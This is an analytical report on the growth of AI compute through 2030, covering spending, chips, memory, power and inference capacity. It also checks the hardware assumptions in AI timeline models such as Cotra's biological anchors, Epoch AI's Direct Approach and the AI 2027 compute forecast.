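The largest cloud companies have been increasing capital spending by about 70% a year. Combined with a 49% annual gain in price-performance, this means new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). Most of that growth in spending may not be repeatable. Total spending on AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and five of the biggest spenders were on course to spend more than their operating cash flow by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. Once a developer's share of the world's compute stops rising, its compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if the world's spending grows about 2.7-fold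 a year (4 / 1.49).

Developers that rent their compute do not benefit directly from cheaper hardware. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that its spending has grown faster than OpenAI's, which triples each year. In a year when rents rise by 30%, spending four times as much buys only 3.1 times as much compute.

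### Chips, memory and packaging

Chip supply can expand quickly. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents. That was double the computing power it shipped in the previous quarter, as Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, and more than OpenAI's fleet had at the end of 2025.

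A chip's speed is a poor measure of the manufacturing capacity it uses. A Blackwell chip joins two large processor dies in one package, while the H100 has one. The Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so each of its dies is only 1.27 times as fast as the H100's. If die production is the limit, replacing H100s with GB200s adds far less compute than a chip-by-chip comparison suggests. The larger package also uses more packaging capacity.

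Memory has been scarce in 2026, and each new generation of AI chip needs more of it. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 80 gigabytes for the H100. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives 13.4 terabytes for a rack of 72 GB200s and 20.7 for a rack of 72 GB300s, or 186 and 288 gigabytes per chip. Nvidia could therefore build only about two thirds as many GB300s as GB200s from a fixed supply of memory. By the end of 2025, the GB300 already accounted for more than half of the spending on AI chips that Epoch AI tracks. It is no faster than the GB200 at 16 bits, so a memory shortage would reduce the supply of H100-equivalents even if dies were plentiful. The additional memory does let a chip serve more users or process longer documents.

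### Does power limit AI in the United States?

Pilz and colleagues concluded in 2025 that power would probably be the main constraint on continued growth. If past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts (GW) in June 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial facility uses. It would also need two million chips and $200 billion of hardware, which they thought companies could probably obtain.

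Conditions on the US grid are some evidence for this view. Data centers have had to wait for grid connections, and Ostrovsky notes that US electricity generation has not grown for decades. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale prices rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers. Some industry observers instead blame the grid operator's flawed demand forecasts. They note that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

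However, in a December 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, four Epoch researchers argue that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Companies that cannot get a grid connection can generate their own electricity. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data center running in 122 days. Electricity also costs little compared with chips.

The grid also has spare capacity outside its busiest hours. Ostrovsky reports that it could supply another 76 GW if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% at peak times, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. Operators have not yet solved the technical problems of doing this, especially during training.

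The strongest evidence against a power limit so far is that growth in site power has accelerated. Site power doubled about every 12 or 13 months in the years before 2025 and every ten months since mid-2024. If electricity had been the main limit, growth should have slowed. A shortage could still come later because site power is growing so quickly. OpenAI plans more than 9 GW for its Stargate project in the United States by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026.

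A developer that cannot get enough power at one site may be able to train a model across several. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, although it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Connecting distant sites takes extra equipment, but it means the run is limited by the national power supply rather than the supply at one location.

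### Why peak speed misstates capacity for running models

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, which is a reasonable guide to training capacity. They are much less useful for estimating how many users a developer can serve.

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and each token requires reading the model's weights from memory again. The chips can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the total time depends on whichever takes longer.

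Epoch AI worked this out for one rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. For a group of B users served together, before allowing for real-world inefficiencies, the times are:

arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and moving the data takes 919, so a chip with twice the peak FLOP/s and the same memory would be no faster. Arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 870 users per rack. This threshold is lower for longer prompts, which need more arithmetic per user.

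The number of tokens that a given number of H100-equivalents can generate depends heavily on prompt length. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, which are typical of some AI agents.

Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to compare chips by memory and chip-to-chip links as well as FLOP/s. Li used the index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents therefore understated the growth in capacity to run agents by a factor of almost 1.8.

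Manufacturers report even larger gains. NVIDIA reports that GB300 systems run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as its older H200s. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and Blackwell chips are only 1.6 to 1.8 times as efficient as the H100 at equal precision, so most of the reported gain must come from something other than more efficient arithmetic at the same precision.

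These gains may not continue at the same pace. Worldwide, memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read data, has recently grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, compared with 3.4 for arithmetic speed. But over the longer record of Nvidia's top chips, bandwidth grew more slowly than arithmetic speed. A forecast of serving capacity should therefore specify the model and the type of request, and not assume that tokens per joule will always rise faster than FLOP per joule.

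### A forecast for the largest site in 2030

Chip sales cannot keep growing at their present rate until 2030 if efficiency improves at its normal rate. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would sell about 520 million H100-equivalents in 2029. A GB200 system needs about 1,160 watts per H100-equivalent, including cooling. If efficiency grew 29% a year, that would fall to about 540 watts by then, and the chips sold in 2029 alone would need 280 GW. All the world's AI data centers had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Some constraint will therefore slow the growth, and the forecast depends on which one.

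The data center that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle is a suitable baseline because its compute, power and cost are all known. According to Epoch AI, in spring 2026 it had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 GW of power and $35 billion in capital costs. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent. For power, the GB200 is a better starting point than the less efficient Amazon chips at New Carlisle. It provides about 860,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

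The table estimates how much compute one site could have in mid-2030, four years later, under each of three limits:

- **Power:** The site gets 7 GW, roughly the capacity of the largest US power plant. Efficiency grows 29% a year, the fixed-precision rate.
- **Money:** The site costs $200 billion, which means that budgets grow 55% a year. Price-performance grows 30% a year.
- **Chips:** The site gets two million chips, as in the projection by Pilz and colleagues. Speed per chip grows 38% a year, the 16-bit rate for AI chips in general.

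| Limit | With 2026 hardware | Gain by 2030 | Central forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 GW | 6.1 million | 2.8 times | 17 million | 6 to 47 million |
| $200 billion | 4.0 million | 2.9 times | 11 million | 4 to 32 million |
| Two million chips | 5.1 million | 3.6 times | 18 million | 7 to 51 million |

The intervals use the random-walk method with correlated shocks and K = 0.2, which gives a factor of 2.8 in either direction after four years. They include uncertainty in the hardware trend but not in the 7 GW, $200 billion or two million chips. All three trends use the same K for lack of a better estimate. The money case is a little optimistic because it assumes that buildings and cooling equipment get cheaper per unit of compute as fast as chips do.

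If all three limits apply, money is the tightest constraint in the central case and limits the site to 11 million H100-equivalents, 16 times as many as New Carlisle had in 2026. The median forecast is somewhat lower because any of the three trends might turn out badly, and the tightest constraint sets the total. If the errors in the trends were independent, the median would be about 9 million. They are correlated, since better chips improve all three, so the median is probably between 9 and 11 million.

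An error in the efficiency forecast has little effect while the budget limits compute. Efficiency would have to fall about a third below its central path before the 7 GW of power became the tighter limit. With only 4 GW, the site could power 9.6 million H100-equivalents, and any further shortfall in efficiency would reduce its compute by the same percentage.

### Comparison with the 4 GW training run

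EPRI and Epoch AI project that a single training run could need more than 4 GW by 2030. The central forecast is that a 4 GW site running for 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization would perform 3.3e28 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 1.2e28 to 9.1e28.

A 100-day training run at the 4 GW site would use about 65 times the compute of Grok 4, well below the historical trend. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six. Even fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach 5e29 FLOP by mid-2030, about 15 times the compute of the 100-day run.

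A developer could close the gap by using 10 GW instead of 4, training for 300 days instead of 100, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Together, these changes would multiply the compute by 15. Each is possible, and Ostrovsky estimates that a frontier run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade. But a forecast that continues the historical trend depends on all three changes, or on much faster progress in efficiency.

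The power estimate also depends on how fast efficiency grows. If the 4 GW projection assumes that efficiency grows 40% a year, as EPRI's illustrative figures do, growth of 29% a year over the five years from 2025 would raise the power needed for the same run to 6 GW.

### From one site to a developer's fleet

A developer's total compute in 2030 will be larger than the compute at its biggest site. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 GW, and OpenAI's fleet becomes 29% more efficient each year, it would have about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. That is more than the central forecast for the largest site in mid-2030.

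A frontier developer's compute in 2030 can be estimated as a share of the national total. Ostrovsky estimates that US AI data centers could draw 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. They would hold about 240 million H100-equivalents if all their chips were the newest available, or about 145 million if the chips were two years old on average. A developer with 15% of the lower total would have 22 million, and one with 40% would have 58 million.

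The choice of share changes the forecast by a factor of 2.7, almost as much as efficiency does (2.8). This uncertainty is about how quickly the leading developers' revenue will grow and how much of the world's compute they can outbid others for, so better data on chips would not reduce it.

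## Checking the hardware assumptions in AI timeline models

Most compute-based timeline models have assumed reasonable growth rates for hardware. Their larger errors were in starting values, such as how many FLOP a dollar buys or how much power a chip needs. The modelers could have checked some of these values at the time.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized this kind of forecast by extending the long fall in the price of computing to the point where a cheap computer would match an estimate of the human brain's processing power. According to AI Impacts, price-performance rose about tenfold every four years, or 78% a year, for a quarter of a century before slowing. The rate also depends on the unit. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom that found growth of 51% a year in instructions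 per second per dollar but only 35% in FLOP/s per dollar.

Kurzweil also argued that growth speeds up as one computing technology replaces another, from relays and vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. Because his argument spans several technologies, it does not depend on the ITRS, which covers only integrated circuits. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits such an accelerating curve and gets a current doubling time of 0.93 years, while recent studies find more than two years. The post attributes the difference to the short period those studies cover, which includes only the GPU era. On this view, growth within each technology slows as it matures, and the next technology restores the faster trend. A forecast based on the curve therefore depends on a successor to today's chips arriving soon enough to sustain that trend.

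### Cotra's biological anchors report

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms. She then asked when a developer could afford that much:

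affordable effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

*Transformative AI and Compute* explains that each factor follows a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off. The table combines its figures with those for the same report from Epoch AI and from Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

| Factor | Growth | Where it levels off |
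|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | After six orders of magnitude |
| Spending on the largest training run | Doubles every 2 to 2.5 years from $1 billion in 2025 | At 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Algorithmic progress | Halves the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years | After one to five orders of magnitude |

Cotra chose a hardware doubling time of 2.5 years, or growth of 32% a year, as a compromise. Data from 2008 to 2018 suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 years, but growth had been faster for much longer before that. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 was a big enough improvement on the V100 to suggest 2 to 2.5 years.

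Cotra also listed improvements that could together raise FLOP per dollar 144-fold in about 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of three, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of six. The remaining factor of eight would come from cheaper chips, as manufacturers spread research costs over longer product lives, lowered prices and gained from larger production volumes. A 144-fold gain over 20 years is 28% a year, slightly below her assumed rate.

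Of all the report's quantitative estimates, Cotra wrote, "I consider these forecasts the most likely to be knowably mistaken". In the same passage, which Hadshar quotes, she says she had neither read the semiconductor industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed hardware experts. She considered the forecast solid only until about 2040.

The growth rate has held up well, since price-performance has historically improved by about 30% a year. The starting value was much worse. The 2020 report assumed that a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP in 2025, and in 2022 Cotra raised this to 3.8e18, almost ten times as much. She gave three reasons:

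- The A100 delivered two to three times as much compute per dollar as the V100, which she had used as her reference.
- Large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price.
- Utilization had risen from about a third to about half.

These corrections multiply to a factor of between 6 and 14. At a doubling every 2.5 years, the starting error equaled about eight years of hardware progress.

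Chip prices allow a rough check of the corrected figure. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia disclosed that it had earned $100 billion from four million H100s and H200s, or $25,000 each. An H100 that runs for three years at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic performs 1.5e18 FLOP per dollar of its price. Under the same assumptions, a GB200 chip, at about $37,500, performs 2.5e18. The 2020 assumption was therefore about six times too low for the best chips of 2025, and the corrected figure was about 1.5 times too high. Both chips' FLOP-per-dollar figures would be lower if they included the cost of servers, buildings and electricity.

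Later evidence showed a larger error in Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress than in her assumptions about physical compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a model that Tom Davidson built on Cotra's. Both models implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data put the growth at 10.7-fold. Faster algorithmic progress, at threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold, accounted for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from physical compute, including longer training runs, which neither model considered.

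Cotra's ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar has not been tested yet, but it looks too high for conventional chips because the dollar also has to pay for electricity. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 24 million joules, so even free chips would have to perform about 4e16 FLOP per joule to reach the ceiling. That is about 140 times Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the physical limit for 16-bit arithmetic (2.9e14 FLOP per joule) and about 9 times their estimate for 4-bit arithmetic (4.7e15).

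Cotra expected that optical computing or another new technology might eventually take over, and the ceiling makes sense only if one does. But FLOP per dollar would not reach the 16-bit limit until about 2052 if it grew at her rate from the corrected value.

### The superforecasters' hardware forecasts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of them answered each of three questions on computing prices, training costs and algorithms. Hadshar converted the median answers into inputs for Cotra's model.

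| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 for 2025 | 7e17 for 2024 | 1.5e18 (H100), 2.5e18 (GB200) |
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | About 2.6 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion for 2025 | $35 million for 2024 | $330 million to $670 million (Grok 4) |
| Doubling time of that cost after 2025 | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | Too early to judge |
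| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 0.6 years |

The Grok 4 range comes from dividing the model's 5e26 FLOP by the compute that a dollar buys. The low end counts only the price of H100s, and the high end uses the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site, $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At either end, Cotra's forecast was within a factor of about three, while the superforecasters' forecast was too low by a factor of at least nine. The superforecasters did better than Cotra on algorithms, although their question covered only image recognition.

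Some of the difference in FLOP per dollar arises because the tournament asked about retail prices at launch, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get. Even so, Hadshar found that by 2023 the measured value had already passed the top of the superforecasters' 90% interval for 2024. This result depends on the assumed utilization. The H100 performs 3.7e18 FLOP per dollar at peak speed, well above the interval, but at 40% utilization it is right at the interval's upper end of 1.5e18.

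Outdated data explain much of the error. One team noted that five of its eight forecasters had relied on faulty data, mostly an old Wikipedia table of GPU prices, and concluded that "the team forecast is also faulty". Some predicted future prices worse than those already available. The ITRS made the same mistake with clock frequency in 2011.

Many superforecasters forecast training costs by applying a modest multiplier to current spending. They argued that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that developers might run short of training text. These arguments were reasonable at the time, but the tournament closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and spending then rose quickly.

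The superforecasters' caution about hardware may still prove right in the long run. They mentioned physical limits, a possible war over Taiwan and the slowdown of Moore's law, none of which could be tested by 2025. Their 90% interval for the doubling time is 2.6 to 7.5 years, with the historical rate at the fast end.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a timeline model published in 2023, estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from how language models improve with scale. It allows for more uncertainty about hardware than Cotra did. Its hardware forecast combines the GPU speed trend from *Predicting GPU Performance*, which levels off between 2027 and 2035, with a gain from specialized circuits and lower precision, which the model limits to 250-fold.

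Epoch AI chose the rate of the specialization gain through an internal poll. The median of the published distribution is 26% a year, with a 90% interval of 7% to 111%. At the median rate, the gain would take 24 years from 2022 to reach its limit. Epoch AI based the limit on the record of Google's AI chips, the first of which was 15 to 30 times as fast as GPUs of its time.

To convert speed into FLOP per dollar, the model assumes a price of $5,000 per GPU and a lifetime that depends on how fast hardware improves:

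lifetime in years = 1.2 / (0.1 + yearly growth in FLOP/s)

In the model, owners replace a chip after three years if growth is 30% but keep it for 12 if there is no growth, which quadruples the FLOP they get per dollar of hardware. Keeping it that long is sensible if hardware is the only cost, but the model leaves out electricity. Including servers and cooling, an H100 uses about $2,300 of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over 12 years that would cost about $28,000, more than the chip.

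The starting values are also out of date. The model begins with 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2023. For a $5,000 GPU that lasts three years, this means sustaining about 21 trillion FLOP/s. An H100 at 40% utilization sustains about 19 times as much and costs five times as much, so it performs almost four times as many FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI described the model's value as in line with the GPUs then used for large training runs, most of which predated the H100.

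Epoch AI revised the model several times in 2023, changing its assumptions about investment, algorithms and the compute needed, but its list of updates shows no change to the hardware inputs. The published code is a safer basis for rebuilding the model than the printed equations, two of which do not match the text. One makes 250 the minimum specialization gain instead of the maximum, and the other calculates a chip's lifetime from the ratio of successive years' speeds instead of the growth rate.

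### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* of April 2025, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, starts from chip manufacturing instead of money:

new capacity = chip area produced × performance per unit of area

Dean expected chip performance per unit of area to grow 1.35-fold a year, a rate taken from Epoch AI, and the chip area produced to grow 1.65-fold. Together, these rates increase the computing power produced each year about 2.2-fold and the world's total stock about 2.25-fold. The area estimate assumes that packaging and high-bandwidth memory capacity doubles each year, then divides that growth by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make. Dean called the forecast "uncertain but informed" but gave no intervals.

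Dean's forecast put the stock at 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that total to January 8. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of sales by the end of 2025 to 20 million, of which about 16 million were probably running. Dean's 18 million falls between the estimates of chips sold and chips running.

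The two counts use nearly the same unit. Epoch AI compares chips by peak 8-bit speed, while Dean used total processing performance, which multiplies speed by the number of bits. The measures agree for the H100 and the GB200, but total processing performance rates the GB300 1.5 times as high because of its faster 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had shipped 940,000 of these chips by October 2025, so switching to Dean's unit would add only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Dean also included an assumed two million from before 2023, while Epoch AI counts the main manufacturers' sales since 2022.

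The forecast was accurate partly because two errors canceled. Dean started from 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, but Epoch AI's data, which show the stock tripling in 2025, imply about 6.7 million. Dean then expected companies to produce 11 million during 2025, but they sold about 13 million. Dean was also forecasting only nine months ahead.

Its estimate for the leading AI company was close too. Dean estimated that company's share at 9% of the world total around the end of 2025, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million.

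### Why the power estimates differ by a factor of two

Dean expected the world's AI data centers to need 15 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by then needed about 30 GW. Both figures are for the peak power of whole facilities, so the gap doesn't arise because one counts only the chips or uses average power.

| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold |
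| Facility power | 15 GW | 30 GW |
| Average power per H100-equivalent | 0.83 kW | 1.5 kW |
| Facility power for one H100 | 1.0 kW | 1.75 kW |
| Facility power divided by the chip's rated power | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Almost all of the gap comes from overhead. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so Dean's 1.0 kW leaves only 300 watts for the rest of the server, networking, cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI multiplies rated power by 2.5 to cover these, which gives 1.75 kW per H100. Using that figure would raise Dean's total from 15 to 26 GW, and also accounting for the larger stock would raise it to 29 GW.

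Epoch AI's overhead figure may be somewhat too high for older chips, because it comes from GB200 systems. xAI's data center in Memphis needed about 1.5 kW per H100. With that value, the world total would be about 25 GW, still far above the forecast.

Dean's assumed rate of progress was more accurate than the starting value. The forecast used Epoch AI's FP32 trend of 26% a year for energy efficiency, which is within the range chips have achieved at fixed precision. But the error in the starting value carries through to every later year. For the end of 2027, Dean forecast 62 GW worldwide, with about 50 GW of it in the United States, or roughly 3.5% of US generating capacity. Using Epoch AI's overhead raises these figures to about 109 GW worldwide and 6% of US capacity.

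The power error did not affect the compute forecast, because Dean calculated power from the number of chips and never used it as a limit. The model could therefore be right about compute in 2025 and still miss a power shortage later.

For 2026, Dean forecast $600 billion of spending on 25 million new H100-equivalents, or $24,000 each. New Carlisle cost about twice as much per H100-equivalent, but total spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 was approaching $1 trillion, which made up for much of the higher unit cost.

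Compute now seems likely to exceed the forecast. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, 65.5% of the total for the listed companies. Together, those companies therefore shipped about 4.5 million that quarter, an annual rate of 18 million. Reaching 25 million in 2026 would require only 39% more. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would be 54 million at the end of 2026, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million.

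Dean expected growth in the number of chips produced to slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, once AI chips had used up the spare capacity of the most advanced factories. The forecast does not include a slowdown in how fast each chip improves.

In later online comments, Dean, writing as romeo, attributed the 1.35-fold growth in performance per area mainly to denser transistors (about 1.25-fold a year), with chip design adding about 1.1-fold. If AI does not match human abilities before 2045, Dean expects performance per area to grow about 1.25-fold a year until then, with density growing 1.1-fold to 1.2-fold. Even that forecast may be optimistic, because density grows only about 5% a year at TSMC's recent pace.

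### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model forecasts when AI will reach Automated Coder, a milestone at which the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute the milestone requires based on the length of programming tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

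Hardware affects the forecast through the growth of effective compute, so a model without compute as an input could not show the effect of a hardware slowdown. One could question whether compute is the right input, because AI's abilities may have tracked calendar time about as closely as they tracked compute. But both patterns can hold only while compute grows steadily, and if a large drop in investment would slow AI progress, a smaller one should slow it somewhat.

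AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of the forecasters, Daniel, moved his median date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. The next update moved the dates slightly earlier again. Forecasts that change this quickly are hard to use as a test of hardware assumptions, because a new estimate of AI's abilities can outweigh several years of error in chip efficiency.

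### Single growth rates

Several of these models use one growth rate for hardware and give little or no range for it.

| Forecast | Quantity | Growth per year | 90% interval | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | FLOP per dollar | 32% | None | After six orders of magnitude |
| Superforecasters | FLOP per dollar | 18% | 10% to 31% | Included in their forecast for 2050 |
| Direct Approach | Gain from specialization | 26% | 7% to 111% | At a 250-fold gain |
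| Dean | Performance per chip area | 35% | None | Only in chip output, after 2027 |

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, criticized Cotra's model for treating the rates for compute prices and algorithms as fixed values instead of distributions that change over time, which made the results too certain. Readers could change the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to see the results at another growth rate, but not how likely that rate is.

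The random-walk method estimates the uncertainty that a fixed rate leaves out. From 2025 to 2050, Cotra's doubling time implies a 1,024-fold gain in FLOP per dollar. With K = 0.2, 15 years of past data and independent shocks, the 90% interval runs from about 60-fold to 18,000-fold. Allowing for a break in the trend would widen it further.

A model that caps hardware efficiency can still miss a trend break that comes long before the cap. Cotra's curve stays close to its original growth rate for decades and slows only as it nears its limit, but the end of Dennard scaling slowed efficiency growth when chips were still many orders of magnitude from any physical limit. Of these models, the Direct Approach comes closest to including a trend break, because its GPU trend levels off within about a decade.

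### Affordable compute may need too much power

Cotra's model, the tournament and the Direct Approach all calculate compute from spending, which works only while developers can get enough electricity. Cotra estimated that by 2040 a project could spend $100 billion on compute for one training run. At her corrected price and growth rate, that would buy 2.4e31 FLOP.

If chip efficiency grows 29% a year from the B200's level, a 100-day run of that size in 16-bit arithmetic would need about 130 GW, assuming 40% utilization and that 41% of site power reaches the chips. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve this to about 65 GW, and extending the run to 300 days as well would cut it to about 22 GW. The run might be possible, but power could limit its size more than the budget does.

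The error arises because price-performance can improve in ways that save no energy. In Cotra's 144-fold gain, the factor of eight from cheaper chips does not increase FLOP per joule. The remaining 18-fold gain over 20 years averages only 16% a year, and part of that would come from reducing the cost of communication between chips.

Dean has argued for replacing price-performance with performance per unit of chip area, because chip prices include profit margins that could fall if demand weakened. This is reasonable when manufacturing is the constraint, but it does not account for limits on power, since a chip can do more work per square millimeter by drawing more power. A model needs a separate power limit with either measure.

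### Peak speeds at different precisions

Several of the growth rates also mix gains from better chips with gains from lower precision. Cotra's factor of six for deep learning chips includes a factor of two for moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. AI chips already support 8-bit arithmetic, so developers cannot gain that factor again.

The effect is larger in Dean's measure. Each of the two processor dies in a GB300 is about 1.27 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so performance per unit of area grew 8% a year over the three years between the chips. Total processing performance also counts faster 4-bit arithmetic, which raises the gain to 1.9-fold, or 24% a year. Both rates are below the 35% that Dean assumed, but the choice of measure changes the growth rate threefold.

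Using an old precision throughout causes the opposite error. An earlier Epoch AI study of GPU price-performance used the 32-bit speeds of 470 chips released from 2006 to 2021, so its trend leaves out the large gain from tensor cores. The Direct Approach adds specialization gains to a 32-bit trend to correct for this, but phases them in slowly from 2022. At its median rate, the gain doesn't reach 15-fold until 2034, although tensor cores already gave the H100 a speedup of that size in 2022.

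## Testing how far a hardware error moves a timeline

In a short forecast, halving the growth of chip efficiency delays the result by about two months. The same error can delay it by two decades if efficiency is the only input still improving.

### The calculation

The core of a compute-based timeline model is one division:

years to threshold = gap / (growth from spending + growth from efficiency + growth from algorithms)

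The gap is the missing effective compute in orders of magnitude, and each growth rate is in orders of magnitude a year.

As an illustration, suppose a capability needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, training compute grows fivefold a year, and algorithms improve threefold a year. Hardware efficiency accounts for a factor of 1.4 of the yearly compute growth. The remaining factor of about 3.6 is labeled "spending", though it also includes longer runs and lower precision. In orders of magnitude per year, spending contributes 0.553, hardware efficiency 0.146 and algorithms 0.477. These add up to 1.176, so the gap of three orders of magnitude closes in 2.55 years.

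Halving the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency lowers annual growth from 40% to 18%, about what chips would achieve if voltage stayed fixed and only capacitance improved. The table shows the effect in three situations.

| What keeps growing | Efficiency's share of log growth | Years at 40% | Years at 18% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, efficiency and algorithms | 12% | 2.55 | 2.72 | 2 months |
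| Efficiency and algorithms | 23% | 4.8 | 5.5 | 8 months |
| Efficiency only | 100% | 21 | 41 | More than 20 years |

For small errors, the percentage change in the waiting time is roughly the percentage error in efficiency's log growth multiplied by efficiency's share of total log growth. That share is small while developers are rapidly adding chips and power. It rises when those other sources of growth run out, which is most likely in scenarios where the threshold is reached late. A rough efficiency estimate is therefore enough for forecasting a median a few years away, but estimating the chance that a capability takes until 2045 or later requires a more careful one.

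The last row may even be too optimistic, because conventional chips might never reach the 1,000-fold gain it requires from efficiency alone. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the physical limit allows only about a 130-fold gain over the B200 at 16 bits.

An error in the compute threshold usually shifts the date more than an error in efficiency growth does. In the first row, misjudging the threshold by a factor of 1.6 shifts the date as much as halving efficiency growth. Cotra's starting value for FLOP per dollar was off by almost a factor of ten, which would shift the date by about ten months in the first row and nearly seven years in the last.

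### If funding levels off after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on LessWrong, argues that spending growth will end soon. Nesov puts recent growth in training compute at 3.55-fold a year, mainly because budgets have risen. At that rate, compute grows about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. By then a single training system would cost around $140 billion, and few companies could keep multiplying that sum. Compute would then grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year, and another 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years.

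Nesov's scenario assumes that no AI breakthrough in the meantime brings in enough revenue to pay for further growth, and that the 2028 systems get built. One such system would run at about 1.5e22 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the equivalent of 15 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion, among the largest known plans, should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million at the start of 2028. If the biggest systems arrive late, spending may keep growing for longer, from a lower base.

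Romeo Dean objected that chipmakers' profit margins should shrink. Nesov replied that eliminating them would cut the cost of a system by about 60% at most, a one-time gain equal to 2.8 years of progress at the slower rate. Dean multiplied 1.3-fold annual growth in chip production by 1.2-fold annual growth in chip performance to estimate a combined rate of about 1.56-fold a year. Nesov reached nearly the same figure by assuming the largest budgets grow 10% a year, and the two agreed that roughly 1.55-fold was plausible from 2028 to 2045. At that rate, a 2,000-fold gain takes about 17 years.

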